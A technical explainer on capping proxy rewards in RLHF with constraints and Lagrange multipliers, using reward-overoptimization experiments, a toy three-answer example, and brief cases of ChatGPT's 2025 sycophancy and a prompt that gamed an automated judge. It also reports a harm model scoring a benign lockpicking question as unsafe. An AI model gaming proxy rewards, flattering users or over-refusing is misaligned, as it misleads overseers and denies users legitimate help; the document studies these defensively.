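# Capping proxy rewards with constraints set by sparse checks of the true reward

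## What does it mean to cap a proxy reward, and why do it?

Capping a proxy reward means training an AI model to raise a score that people trust only up to a point, and limiting how far the score rises. The developer chooses a target value, trains the model until its outputs reach that value on average, and then holds the average there even though more training could raise it.

Developers want a language model whose answers people would judge good after careful reading, but careful reading is slow and expensive. So they train the model on a substitute that a computer can quickly calculate for any answer, called the *proxy reward* and written r. The judgement it stands in for is the *true reward*, written R, and a paid judgement of one answer is a *true-reward check*, or true label. The model being trained is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question.

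The best-known procedure of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences. Finally, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages. A newer stage rewards the policy when an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests, accepts its answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, count these checkers as proxies too, because a checker that looks only at the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation.

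Before reward training starts, developers set aside a copy of the model, the *reference policy*. They measure how far training has carried the policy from it by the *KL divergence*:

KL = the average, over answers y drawn from the policy, of log( policy's probability of y / reference probability of y )

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If the policy becomes certain of an answer that had a probability of 1% under the reference, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6.

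### Overoptimization

If training pushes the proxy reward high enough, the true reward often starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising. This is called *overoptimization*. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. An overoptimized policy may get high proxy scores on new questions too, but those scores no longer track quality.

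The standard measurement of how true reward changes as a policy is optimized against a proxy comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models of the GPT-3 generation. Measuring true reward with humans would have taken far more labels than a research team can afford, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the *gold reward*. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The team used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimized a policy against each of them. Because the gold model could score answers without human labels, the team could measure the gold reward at every stage of optimization.

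The experiments used both reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's parameters, and best-of-n selection, which draws n answers from an unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. It equals log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

Under both methods the average gold reward rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n the team fitted the curve

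R(d) = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

The coefficient α sets how fast true reward grows at the start, and β sets how quickly that growth slows. The slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score itself.) A different curve, d(α − β log d), fitted better for reinforcement learning. The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000 and found that the prediction held. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and so a later and higher peak.

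On a single question, the gold reward can change less smoothly than the averages suggest. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the winning answer among ten draws was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among a hundred draws it was a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000 it was a pothole, with 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model thus scored the pothole above the sponge. That model is a stand-in for people, and Gao and colleagues name as the main limit of their work that it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

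Gao and colleagues expect most of the decline in true reward to come from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and the policy then produces answers so long that this no longer holds. Random error in the proxy does not explain the decline. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on it would partly select for lucky errors, but the average true reward would still rise whenever the proxy did.

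Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence limit tuned for one method is little help in setting one for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold reward. This is some support for setting the limit in units of proxy reward. The usual way to limit divergence, a KL penalty, acted like early stopping in these experiments. The run settled sooner, but the gold reward was no better at any given divergence. The team warned that this finding could depend heavily on training settings.

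The effect that Gao and colleagues measured also appears in other models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced it with openly available ones, and the survey by Wang and colleagues collects later cases. Policies trained directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, can start to degrade before one full pass through the data. Reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring do better on validation tests, but much of that advantage shrinks or reverses once a policy trains against them. Editing a prompt can also produce the effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that a revised prompt raised a system's pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's favoured vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

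Training the proxy on more preference data raises the peak gold reward, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, although the plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Multiplying the comparisons by 500 raises that square root only from about 2.5 to 3.6. At that rate, few developers will buy enough preference data to be able to ignore where the peak is.

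### Three answers

As a toy example, suppose a question has three possible answers. A is curt, B is good, and C is long, confident and wrong.

| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward r | True reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | −1 |

The proxy correctly scores B above A. Its score for C is badly wrong, but the reference policy almost never produces C, so the error would barely show up in a sample of ordinary answers.

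Training follows the rule that Aouad and colleagues use as an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The rule multiplies each reference probability by e raised to the power (pressure × proxy reward), then rescales the products to sum to 1. At pressure 1.6, the three products are 0.70, 1.44 and 0.245, and dividing by their total gives probabilities of 0.29, 0.60 and 0.10.

| Optimization pressure | A | B | C | KL divergence | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
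|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 1.6 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 0.17 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from A to B, and both averages rise. But each extra unit of pressure multiplies the odds of C against B by about 2.7, so C eventually overtakes B despite its tiny starting share. Between pressure 1.6 and 2, B gains three percentage points and C gains six. Without a limit, the policy ends up always answering C, with a perfect proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −1.

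The true reward peaks when the average proxy reward is about 0.81. That value is the *proxy point*.

### Three instructions to a trainer

Suppose a developer wants training to end near the third row of the table. There are three kinds of instruction to give.

One method is to maximise a weighted sum, the simplest being the average proxy reward minus a fixed weight times the KL divergence. In the example, the weight is 1 divided by the pressure. A weight of 0.625 leads to the peak, 0.5 overshoots it with an average proxy reward of 0.95, and 0.33 overshoots further, reaching 1.32. The weight sets how much extra proxy reward justifies each additional unit of divergence, but the developer can only find out what reward and divergence it produces by training.

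When several proxy rewards are added together, each needs a weight, and adding a new one dilutes the others. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* gives an example from an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT too eager to please. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes, and each had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

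Another option is to maximise the proxy for a fixed number of steps, then stop. This needs no weight, but a step count carries over poorly between runs, because a different learning rate or reward model produces a different policy in the same number of steps. Errors in the step count also matter more late in a run. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run that goes on 10% too long ends with about 21% more divergence.

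The third instruction is to bring the proxy to a value and hold it there. The developer sets a *threshold* θ, here 0.81, and asks for the policy that is closest to the reference among those whose average proxy reward equals θ. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed this for RLHF in 2023, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes a version with a single learned reward model. Training still uses a weight, a Lagrange multiplier, but adjusts it according to how far the average is from θ.

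In the three-answer case, this gives the same policy as the weighted sum with a weight of 0.625. The advantage of a threshold is that the developer has to know how far to trust the proxy reward (here, up to 0.81), which can be compared with evidence about the proxy. With several proxies, each can have its own threshold. If a threshold is wrong, though, training will hold the policy at the wrong point just as reliably.

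Finding the right one is the hard part, because only the true reward, in the last column of the table, peaks in the third row. The average proxy reward and the KL divergence both rise from row to row, and the probability of B, the good answer, is still rising at pressure 2, when the policy has already begun to get worse.

In the experiments, a gold model supplied that column. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them all with both the proxy and the gold model, which took about 700 hours on one high-end chip. Paying people to read all 12.5 million answers would be impractical. Human labels are also noisy. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%, and that noise could hide the drop in the example, which is only 0.03 from pressure 1.6 to 2.

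The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists held-out human judgments among the tests that a finished system needs. Such a test shows how good the final policy is, but it cannot show whether an earlier policy was better unless someone also collected true labels during training. The developer used a proxy to avoid paying for those labels, but needs some of them to learn how far to trust the proxy.

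## How does a constraint take the place of a fixed weight?

Suppose a developer has run enough true-reward checks to place the proxy point of the three-answer example at 0.81. Training still has to bring the average proxy reward to that threshold and keep it there. The Lagrange multiplier does this by rising while the average is below the threshold and falling while it is above.

### The constrained problem

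Reinforcement learning usually starts from a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each action. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is that text with the token added. The *value* of a policy, v, is the average total reward it collects.

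A *constrained* Markov decision process has several rewards. The developer maximises the value of one of them, r₀, and each of the others has to reach a threshold:

maximise v₀, subject to vᵢ ≥ θᵢ for every i from 1 to N

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applied this to language models. In its main versions, r₀ is the negative KL divergence and the other rewards are the proxies, so the policy stays as close to the reference policy as the thresholds allow.

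The *Lagrangian* turns the whole problem into one expression, with a multiplier λᵢ for each threshold:

L = v₀ + Σ λᵢ(vᵢ − θᵢ)

Training searches for the policy that maximizes L and the nonnegative multipliers that minimize it. If a policy misses a threshold, vᵢ − θᵢ is negative and raising λᵢ lowers L without limit, which rules that policy out. If a policy meets every threshold, L is smallest when λᵢ is zero for each threshold it exceeds, which leaves L equal to v₀. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) gives conditions under which there is no *duality gap*, meaning that searching over the multipliers gives the same best value as searching over the policies. This helps because there are only a few multipliers but a vast number of policies.

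### One round of training

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. Each round starts with the policy writing replies to 1,280 conversation openings. Every reply gets a score from each proxy and a score for its divergence from the reference policy. For each of these rewards separately, the algorithm then estimates the *advantage* of every token, which is how much more reward followed that token than the policy usually collects from that point. It combines the advantages into one number:

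mixed advantage = (N − Σ sᵢ) × KL advantage + Σ sᵢ × advantage on proxy i

Here sᵢ is the multiplier after a function has squashed it into the range from 0 to 1. If two proxies have sᵢ of 0.9 and 0.2, the weight on staying near the reference policy is 2 − 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.9. With a single proxy, s corresponds to a plain multiplier λ = s/(1 − s), so s = 0.62 gives λ ≈ 1.6.

The policy update uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy. The update makes tokens with a high mixed advantage more likely. Then each multiplier moves in proportion to θᵢ minus the current average of proxy i. This is gradient descent on L, whose slope with respect to λᵢ is vᵢ − θᵢ.

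The team made two changes to get this to work in practice. Early in training, the learned value estimates were poor enough to make a missed threshold look met, so the team updated the multipliers using the rewards actually collected in the rest of each reply. They also kept the optimizer's momentum low, because with more momentum a multiplier stayed high long after the average had reached its threshold.

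The true reward appears nowhere in this loop. It matters only for setting θ.

### Floors, ceilings and targets

The constraint vᵢ ≥ θᵢ is a floor. Once the proxy's average passes θᵢ, the multiplier falls to zero and training stops rewarding that proxy. But nothing pulls the average back down, so if two proxies are correlated, training that raises one can push the other past its proxy point. A ceiling, vᵢ ≤ θᵢ, adds a penalty only above θᵢ, so something else has to raise the proxy. Usually that is the objective, which then maximises the same quantity that the constraint limits.

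A target, vᵢ = θᵢ, can require raising or lowering the average, so its multiplier may be negative. Suppose the target in the three-answer example were 0.20. The reference policy already averages 0.31, and a positive multiplier would raise that further. A multiplier of −0.55 lowers the average to 0.20 by making the curt answer A more likely. In practice, a negative multiplier is more likely to arise when a second proxy pushes the first above its target. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore squashed the multipliers of targets into the range from −1 to 1. They called the floor version μ-PPO and the target version ξ-PPO.

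### The KL coefficient was already a multiplier

RLHF has had a moving weight of this kind since 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues introduced a rule for adjusting the weight on the KL penalty. Moskovitz and colleagues restate it:

error = (measured KL − KL limit) / KL limit, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

new coefficient = old coefficient × (1 + rate × error)

With a limit of 0.5 and a measured divergence of 0.55, the error is 0.1, and at a rate of 0.1 the coefficient rises by 1%. If the divergence rose to 5, the cut-off would hold the coefficient's rise to 2%. Like a Lagrange multiplier, the coefficient grows while the divergence is over its limit and shrinks while it is under. But the ordinary update adds the violation to the multiplier, while this rule multiplies the coefficient by a positive factor, so the coefficient can approach zero but never reach it or change sign.

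A developer who already runs RLHF with an adaptive KL coefficient can cap a proxy with the same kind of mechanism, applying the limit to the proxy reward instead of the KL divergence.

### Which policy a target selects

For one question, let q(y) be the reference probability of answer y and p(y) its probability after training. The problem is to minimise Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) while Σ p(y)rᵢ(y) = θᵢ for each proxy and the probabilities sum to 1. Give each proxy a multiplier λᵢ and the last condition a multiplier ν. At the minimum, the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to each p(y) is zero:

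log(p(y)/q(y)) + 1 − Σ λᵢrᵢ(y) − ν = 0

Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = q(y) × exp(Σ λᵢrᵢ(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. This *exponential tilt* of the reference policy is the rule behind the three-answer table, with λ as the optimization pressure. With many questions, each has its own Z, but all of them share the same λᵢ, because the threshold applies to the average over questions.

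With fixed weights, training instead maximises Σ wᵢ × (average of rᵢ) − β × KL. The same steps give the policy q(y) × exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ(y)/β) / Z, which is identical to the constrained policy when wᵢ/β = λᵢ. A weighted sum with the right weights can therefore produce any policy that a target can. The constraint only changes how the weights are chosen and what training holds steady when something else changes.

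That can still make a large difference. Suppose the developer replaces the reference policy with one that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. With the old multiplier frozen at 1.6, training now ends at an average proxy reward of 1.18 and a true reward of 0.25. With the old target of 0.81, the multiplier settles at 0.69 and the true reward is 0.44, within 0.01 of the best any multiplier can reach from the new starting point. The old target does well because the proxy point moved only from 0.81 to 0.76. If it had moved far, the old target would have failed too.

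### Finding the multiplier

Return to the original reference policy. The tilt formula makes it possible to re-optimise the policy completely in every round, and then to update the multiplier with a step size of 2:

new λ = λ + 2 × (0.81 − average proxy reward)

| Round | λ | Average proxy reward | Shortfall | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.310 | 0.500 | +1.000 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.599 | 0.211 | +0.422 |
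| 3 | 1.42 | 0.745 | 0.065 | +0.130 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 0.792 | 0.018 | +0.037 |
| 5 | 1.59 | 0.805 | 0.005 | +0.010 |

The multiplier settles near 1.6, the optimization pressure at which the true reward peaks. It got there without anyone knowing that number.

How fast the multiplier settles depends on the variance of the proxy reward among the policy's answers. For the closely related problem of limiting a harm cost, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that the average cost can only fall as the multiplier rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by the weight on the KL divergence. Because the average never rises, they can find the multiplier by binary search on a stored sample of the reference policy's answers, without training the model. In the three-answer example, the KL weight is 1 and the variance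 near the solution is 0.36, so a step size of 2 removes about 72% of the remaining error in each round.

A step size of 6 would remove 216% of it and so overshoot. The multiplier goes from 0 to 3.0, back to −0.03, up to 3.01, and eventually alternates between about −0.06 and 3.02. The proxy reward averages 0.81 over the rounds, exactly the target, but it isn't close to 0.81 in any single round. In one round the policy barely differs from the reference, and in the next it gives the confidently wrong answer C almost four times in ten. The two policies have true rewards of 0.27 and 0.16, when 0.50 was available.

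A threshold that no policy can reach fails differently, because it doesn't cap the proxy reward at all. With θ = 2.5, the shortfall never closes, so λ grows without limit and the policy ends up always answering C.

Real language models cannot be fully re-optimised in each round, but their multipliers can follow a similar path. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) started from a model already tuned with a fixed multiplier of 2 and trained it for only 20 more steps. The multiplier rose while the harm cost was above its threshold and fell once the cost had dropped below it. The threshold, 1.495, was picked because it gave a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, so it was tuned by looking at results, much as a weight is.

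### Why freezing the right multiplier sometimes fails

Once λ = 1.6 is known, it can be fixed there without further updates, at least when the objective includes the KL divergence and training can find the best policy. The divergence is strictly convex in the policy's probabilities, so its negative, which training maximises, is strictly concave. Therefore, for each λ, exactly one policy, the tilt, maximises the Lagrangian.

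Freezing the multiplier at its correct value can fail when the objective is linear in the probabilities, as an ordinary average reward is. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives an example with one state and two actions, where x is the probability of the first action and the goal is to minimise x subject to x ≥ 1/2. The answer is 1/2. The Lagrangian is x + λ(1/2 − x), and at the correct multiplier, λ = 1, it equals 1/2 for every x. With the multiplier frozen there, the right policy scores no better than always or never taking the first action. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well against someone who plays at random, but only random play can't be exploited if the opponent adapts.

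In the linear case, a constraint does more than choose the weights, because it may require a policy that randomises, while a fixed reward in a Markov decision process always has a best policy that does not. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a policy under M constraints needs at most M more actions than a non-randomised policy uses. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) makes the more general point that no reward that stays fixed over time can express every goal in a class that includes constrained problems.

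The relative speed of the two updates also matters. In Szepesvári's simulation, x settled at 1/2 only when the multiplier moved faster than the policy. When the policy moved faster, x kept swinging between its extremes, and he notes that nearly all the constrained-learning papers using two speeds had made the policy the faster one. The three-answer example does the same, since the policy re-optimises fully before each multiplier step. It still converges because the KL term makes the best policy change smoothly as λ changes.

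Ceilings on the proxy come closest to the bad case. If the three-answer example has no KL term and the goal is the highest average proxy reward that does not exceed 0.81, the correct multiplier is 1 and the penalty cancels the objective completely. A policy that answers A 59.5% of the time and C the other 40.5% is then one of the optimal solutions, though its true reward is −0.405. Moskovitz and colleagues kept a KL penalty in their ceiling runs, but the multipliers and rewards still swung widely in one run they show. They report that such swings are worse when the threshold lies in the middle of a reward's range, and that averaging can hide them. A proxy point will often lie in the middle, above the reference policy's score and below the highest score training could reach.

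### Average policies and final policies

Most guarantees for this kind of training concern averages over the run, but developers deploy the last policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains the gap with a problem in which one variable is adjusted to maximise the product x·y and the other to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. Simultaneous gradient steps make the variables circle this solution, and each update multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + step²). With a step of 0.1, they move about 0.5% further away each time.

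A developer can average the policies or the multipliers after the run, and the results differ. In the three-answer example with a step size of 6, choosing at random between the two alternating policies gives an average proxy reward of 0.81 and a true reward of about 0.22. Averaging the two multipliers instead gives λ = 1.48, and the tilt for that λ has a proxy reward of 0.77 and a true reward of 0.50. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) defines its final policy by the multiplier's average over the run. In that paper's simulation, the policy is a formula for choosing between stored answers, so a new multiplier gives a new policy without further training. With a large neural network, the developer would have to train again at the averaged multiplier.

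Li and colleagues instead change the updates with an *optimistic* method, which replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If the shortfall from a threshold was 0.5 and is now 0.2, the ordinary update still raises the multiplier in proportion to 0.2. The optimistic update uses 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, so it starts lowering the multiplier before the average reaches the threshold.

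They prove that the policy and multiplier from the last round approach the solution, with a bound on the error that shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof assumes that the policy is a freely adjustable table of probabilities, that some policy meets every threshold with some margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference policy gives every answer some probability. A policy with trained parameters, such as a neural network, is only guaranteed to get within some distance of the solution, and that distance depends on how inexact the updates are.

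Their small demonstration has two answers, a KL weight of 0.05 and a rule that the first answer may have a probability of at most 0.3. The reference policy already gives it exactly 0.3, so the solution is to change nothing. With a step size of 0.6, the standard method oscillates, while the optimistic one settles. The slope result from Chittepu and colleagues helps explain why this case is hard. Dividing the variance of the constrained reward, 0.21, by the KL weight gives a slope of 4.2. A step of 0.6 would therefore make a correction about 2.5 times the size of any small error, even if the policy re-optimised perfectly. A small KL weight brings the problem close to the linear case, where a slight change in the multiplier flips the policy.

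In the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the optimistic method met the safety constraint and the standard method ended with worse safety scores. But the team had deliberately chosen large step sizes that made the standard method unstable. The result is good evidence that optimistic updates tolerate large steps, but not that they beat a carefully tuned standard run. The final scores also came from learned reward and cost models.

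### A fixed penalty that switches on

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, would drop the moving multiplier altogether. They object that it takes tuning, makes training unstable and secures the constraint only on average over the run, and that averaging the parameters of a large model is not possible. Their alternative is a *rectified penalty*, with a fixed weight, that applies only when the average cost is above its threshold d:

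maximise average reward − λ × max(average cost − d, 0)

Unlike the weight in a weighted sum, λ only has to be large enough, not exactly right. In the three-answer example, maximising the proxy with a KL weight of 1/3 would overshoot to an average of 1.32, so training adds a rectified penalty above 0.81. A penalty weight of 0.4 is too weak and leaves the average at 0.88, but weights of 0.5, 1 and 10 all have the same best policy, with an average of 0.81.

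Pandit and colleagues prove that if the penalty weight λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward, the best policy under the penalty exceeds the cost threshold by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the threshold. This minimum weight is correct for rewards between 0 and R_max. If rewards can also be negative, which the theorem's wording allows, the rewards of two policies can differ by as much as 2R_max, so the minimum weight doubles.

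The theorem applies to the best policy, which training may not find. The team also used a moderate λ in the experiments without calculating R_max, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold for the trained models. The switch turns the full penalty on or off depending on which side of the threshold the measured average falls, so sampling noise can flip it when the average is near the threshold. A multiplier builds up gradually, which smooths out some of this noise.

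People preferred the new method's answers in about 60% of comparisons with existing baselines. This is weak evidence for the effect of the penalty alone, because the method also replaced the cost model. Like the multiplier methods, the new method enforces safety only on average over answers.

### Limiting harm and limiting the proxy

Most of this work descends from Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains two models on human preferences, a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* c for harmfulness, and solves

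maximise average r − β × KL, subject to average c ≤ d

The multiplier rises when answers are too harmful on average and falls when they are safer than required. The method has changed little since. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each round still consists of estimating the average reward and cost, updating the multiplier, subtracting the multiplier times the cost from each answer's reward, and taking one PPO step. Some later versions replace the limit on average cost with a limit meant to hold with high confidence.

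Safe RLHF uses the same mathematics as capping a proxy, but it limits harm and lets the helpfulness score rise as far as the KL penalty permits. The policy can therefore still overoptimize helpfulness while obeying the constraint. The developer sets the harm threshold, d, according to how much harm they will accept. The threshold on a proxy is instead a factual claim about where the proxy stops tracking the true reward, so it can be tested against true labels and found wrong.

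A harm limit also relies on a model that can detect the harm. Pandit and colleagues give the example of a novelist who asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The response was that this cannot be done without a lockpick, along with a suggestion to call a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored it 0.80, which counts as unsafe. A cap on the helpfulness proxy doesn't need such a model. In the three-answer example, it holds C to 10% even though nothing in training identified C as wrong. However, the cap restrains good answers with high proxy scores just as much.

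## What happened when composite rewards were trained under constraints?

Moskovitz and colleagues tested their method on a *composite reward*, which combines several proxy rewards. They used two proxies and trained GPT-2 as the policy. GPT-2 is small enough that each run took 8 to 10 hours on a single A100 chip, which let them repeat most experiments with five random seeds.

The policy took a short stretch of conversation from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues between people, and generated the next turn. The data consisted of about 35,000 turns for training, 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing.

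### Two proxies and six metrics

Both proxies compare the policy's reply with the person's reply in the transcript. METEOR measures how much the two replies share words, synonyms and phrasing. The other proxy is a classifier that sorts replies by intent, such as informing, asking or directing. The policy's reply scores 1 if its intent matches that of the person's reply and 0 if it doesn't.

Either proxy can misjudge a good reply. "Congratulations!" and "When do you start?" are both sensible responses to someone who has found a job, but they share no words and are different types of reply.

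The gold reward combined six automatic metrics:

gold reward = ½ × (average of three overlap metrics + average of three diversity metrics)

The overlap metrics (BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2) count short word sequences that the policy's reply shares with the person's. The diversity metrics are the number of distinct three-word sequences, the number that occur only once, and the length of the longest reply. Before averaging, the team rescaled each metric so that its range in earlier runs became 0 to 1.

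The team picked these metrics so that training on either proxy would eventually lower the gold reward. They did not intend the gold reward to model what people prefer. The experiment can therefore show whether a cap stops a separate score from falling, but not whether people would like the replies better. Half of the gold reward also measures overlap with the person's reply, as METEOR does, so the two partly agree by construction. The rescaling magnifies small differences. BLEU can range from 0 to 1, but it stayed around 0.003 in the main runs.

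The team used ten earlier runs that each trained on one proxy alone to set thresholds of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. Since a reply scores either 0 or 1 for intent, a threshold of 0.48 means that 48% of replies should match the person's type.

### Five training methods

| Method | What training maximises | Condition on each proxy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A fixed weighted sum of the proxies, with a limit on KL divergence | None |
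| PPO-SAT | Minus a fixed weighted sum of squared distances from the thresholds | None |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the reference policy | At least the threshold (floor) |
| All-PPO | A weighted sum of the proxies | At most the threshold (ceiling) |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference policy | Exactly the threshold (target) |

Every method ran for 128,000 steps, or 100 rounds of 1,280 replies. PPO weighted intent at 1.0 and METEOR at 0.5, and an adaptive coefficient held the KL divergence to about 0.5. The constrained methods kept the optimizer's momentum at 0.1. They used a sigmoid to bound the multipliers between 0 and 1 for floors, and a tanh to bound them between −1 and 1 for targets.

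PPO-SAT uses the thresholds without multipliers, and it has a flaw when a proxy can only be 0 or 1. If training applies the penalty to each reply, as it would any other reward, then with a threshold of 0.48 a reply of the right type is penalised by (1 − 0.48)² = 0.27 and a reply of the wrong type by 0.48² = 0.23. The wrong type therefore gets a slightly smaller penalty, however rarely the policy produces the right type. The constrained methods avoid this by comparing the threshold with an average over many replies.

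### Results

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO earned the highest gold rewards, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The margins were small. In the team's plots, all five methods stay between about 0.58 and 0.70, and none of the ten pairs of weights that they tried for PPO gets much above 0.66. That leaves a gap of a few hundredths, and because of the rescaling it is hard to say whether someone reading the replies would notice it.

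The multipliers worked roughly as intended. ξ-PPO brought both proxies close to their thresholds. μ-PPO met both floors, but its intent score kept rising past 0.48, which the team thinks may be why it did slightly worse.

All-PPO, the most literal way to cap a proxy, did worse than both. The team attributes this to unstable training, and the one run they show does oscillate. However, they list a sigmoid for All-PPO's multipliers, while the plot of that run labels them as tanh values on a scale that extends well below zero, so it is unclear whether the run had the same settings as the others.

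All-PPO could also have done worse simply because it kept both proxies below their thresholds, even if every run had been stable. In the team's tests with ξ-PPO, holding the proxies too low reduced the gold reward.

In those tests, the team lowered and raised both thresholds by 10%. With the lower pair, about 0.43 and 0.21, the gold reward rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. The policy met the easier targets early, and training could then mostly serve to keep it near the reference. With the higher pair, about 0.53 and 0.25, training pushed the proxies past the point where they were useful, and the gold reward again ended lower.

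High thresholds do harm because of how the mixed advantage weights its terms. If the policy cannot reach either threshold, both squashed multipliers climb towards 1, and the weight on staying near the reference policy, 2 − s₁ − s₂, falls to zero. Training then only maximises the proxies, which the thresholds were meant to prevent.

Being off by 0.05 on the intent threshold and 0.02 on the METEOR threshold at the same time was enough to matter. That accuracy would be hard to reach in practice, because the thresholds would have to come from noisy human labels.

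The team also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds each, after tuning both for the original length. ξ-PPO was more stable. Once a proxy reaches its target, ξ-PPO stops rewarding further increases, whereas a fixed weight keeps rewarding them. A developer using PPO could have stopped at the original length, so this advantage matters most when nobody knows in advance how long to train.

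### How fair was the comparison?

ξ-PPO had the benefit of thresholds found with the gold reward. To make up for this, the team gave PPO and PPO-SAT ten runs each to choose their weights, the same number that they had spent on finding thresholds. For PPO, the ten pairs ranged from four times as much weight on intent as on METEOR to three times as much on METEOR. They varied only those two weights, so a different KL limit might have improved PPO further.

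In theory, training with the right fixed weights leads to the same policy as training toward a target, provided that training finds the best policy and the objective includes the KL divergence. Either the ten pairs missed the right weights, or changing the weights during training helps an imperfect optimizer reach a better policy. The team conjectures that the benefit comes from adjusting the policy and the weights together. A direct test would be to freeze the multipliers at the values where ξ-PPO settles and train a new policy with them. If that policy did as well as ξ-PPO, the constraint would mainly be an efficient way to find good weights.

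The paper's sample replies show how poorly the gold reward measures conversation, since even the policies with the highest gold rewards were poor at it. In one dialogue, a patient complains of a sore throat, a headache and weakness. ξ-PPO's reply is a sensible question about fever, but the reply from μ-PPO, which scored almost as well overall, is a question about what is wrong with the patient's food. In another, the speaker has just been turned down by New York University. PPO-SAT's question about whether something happened is arguably kinder than ξ-PPO's "What did you do?" The paper prints only three dialogues, chosen at random, which is too few to rank the methods.

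### A cap on one learned reward model

The closest later test is in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, which compared a version of ξ-PPO with several other methods, including a new one called BSPO. The policy was Alpaca-7B. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter gold model on 57,000 preference pairs and used it to relabel 30,000 examples. They trained proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on the new labels.

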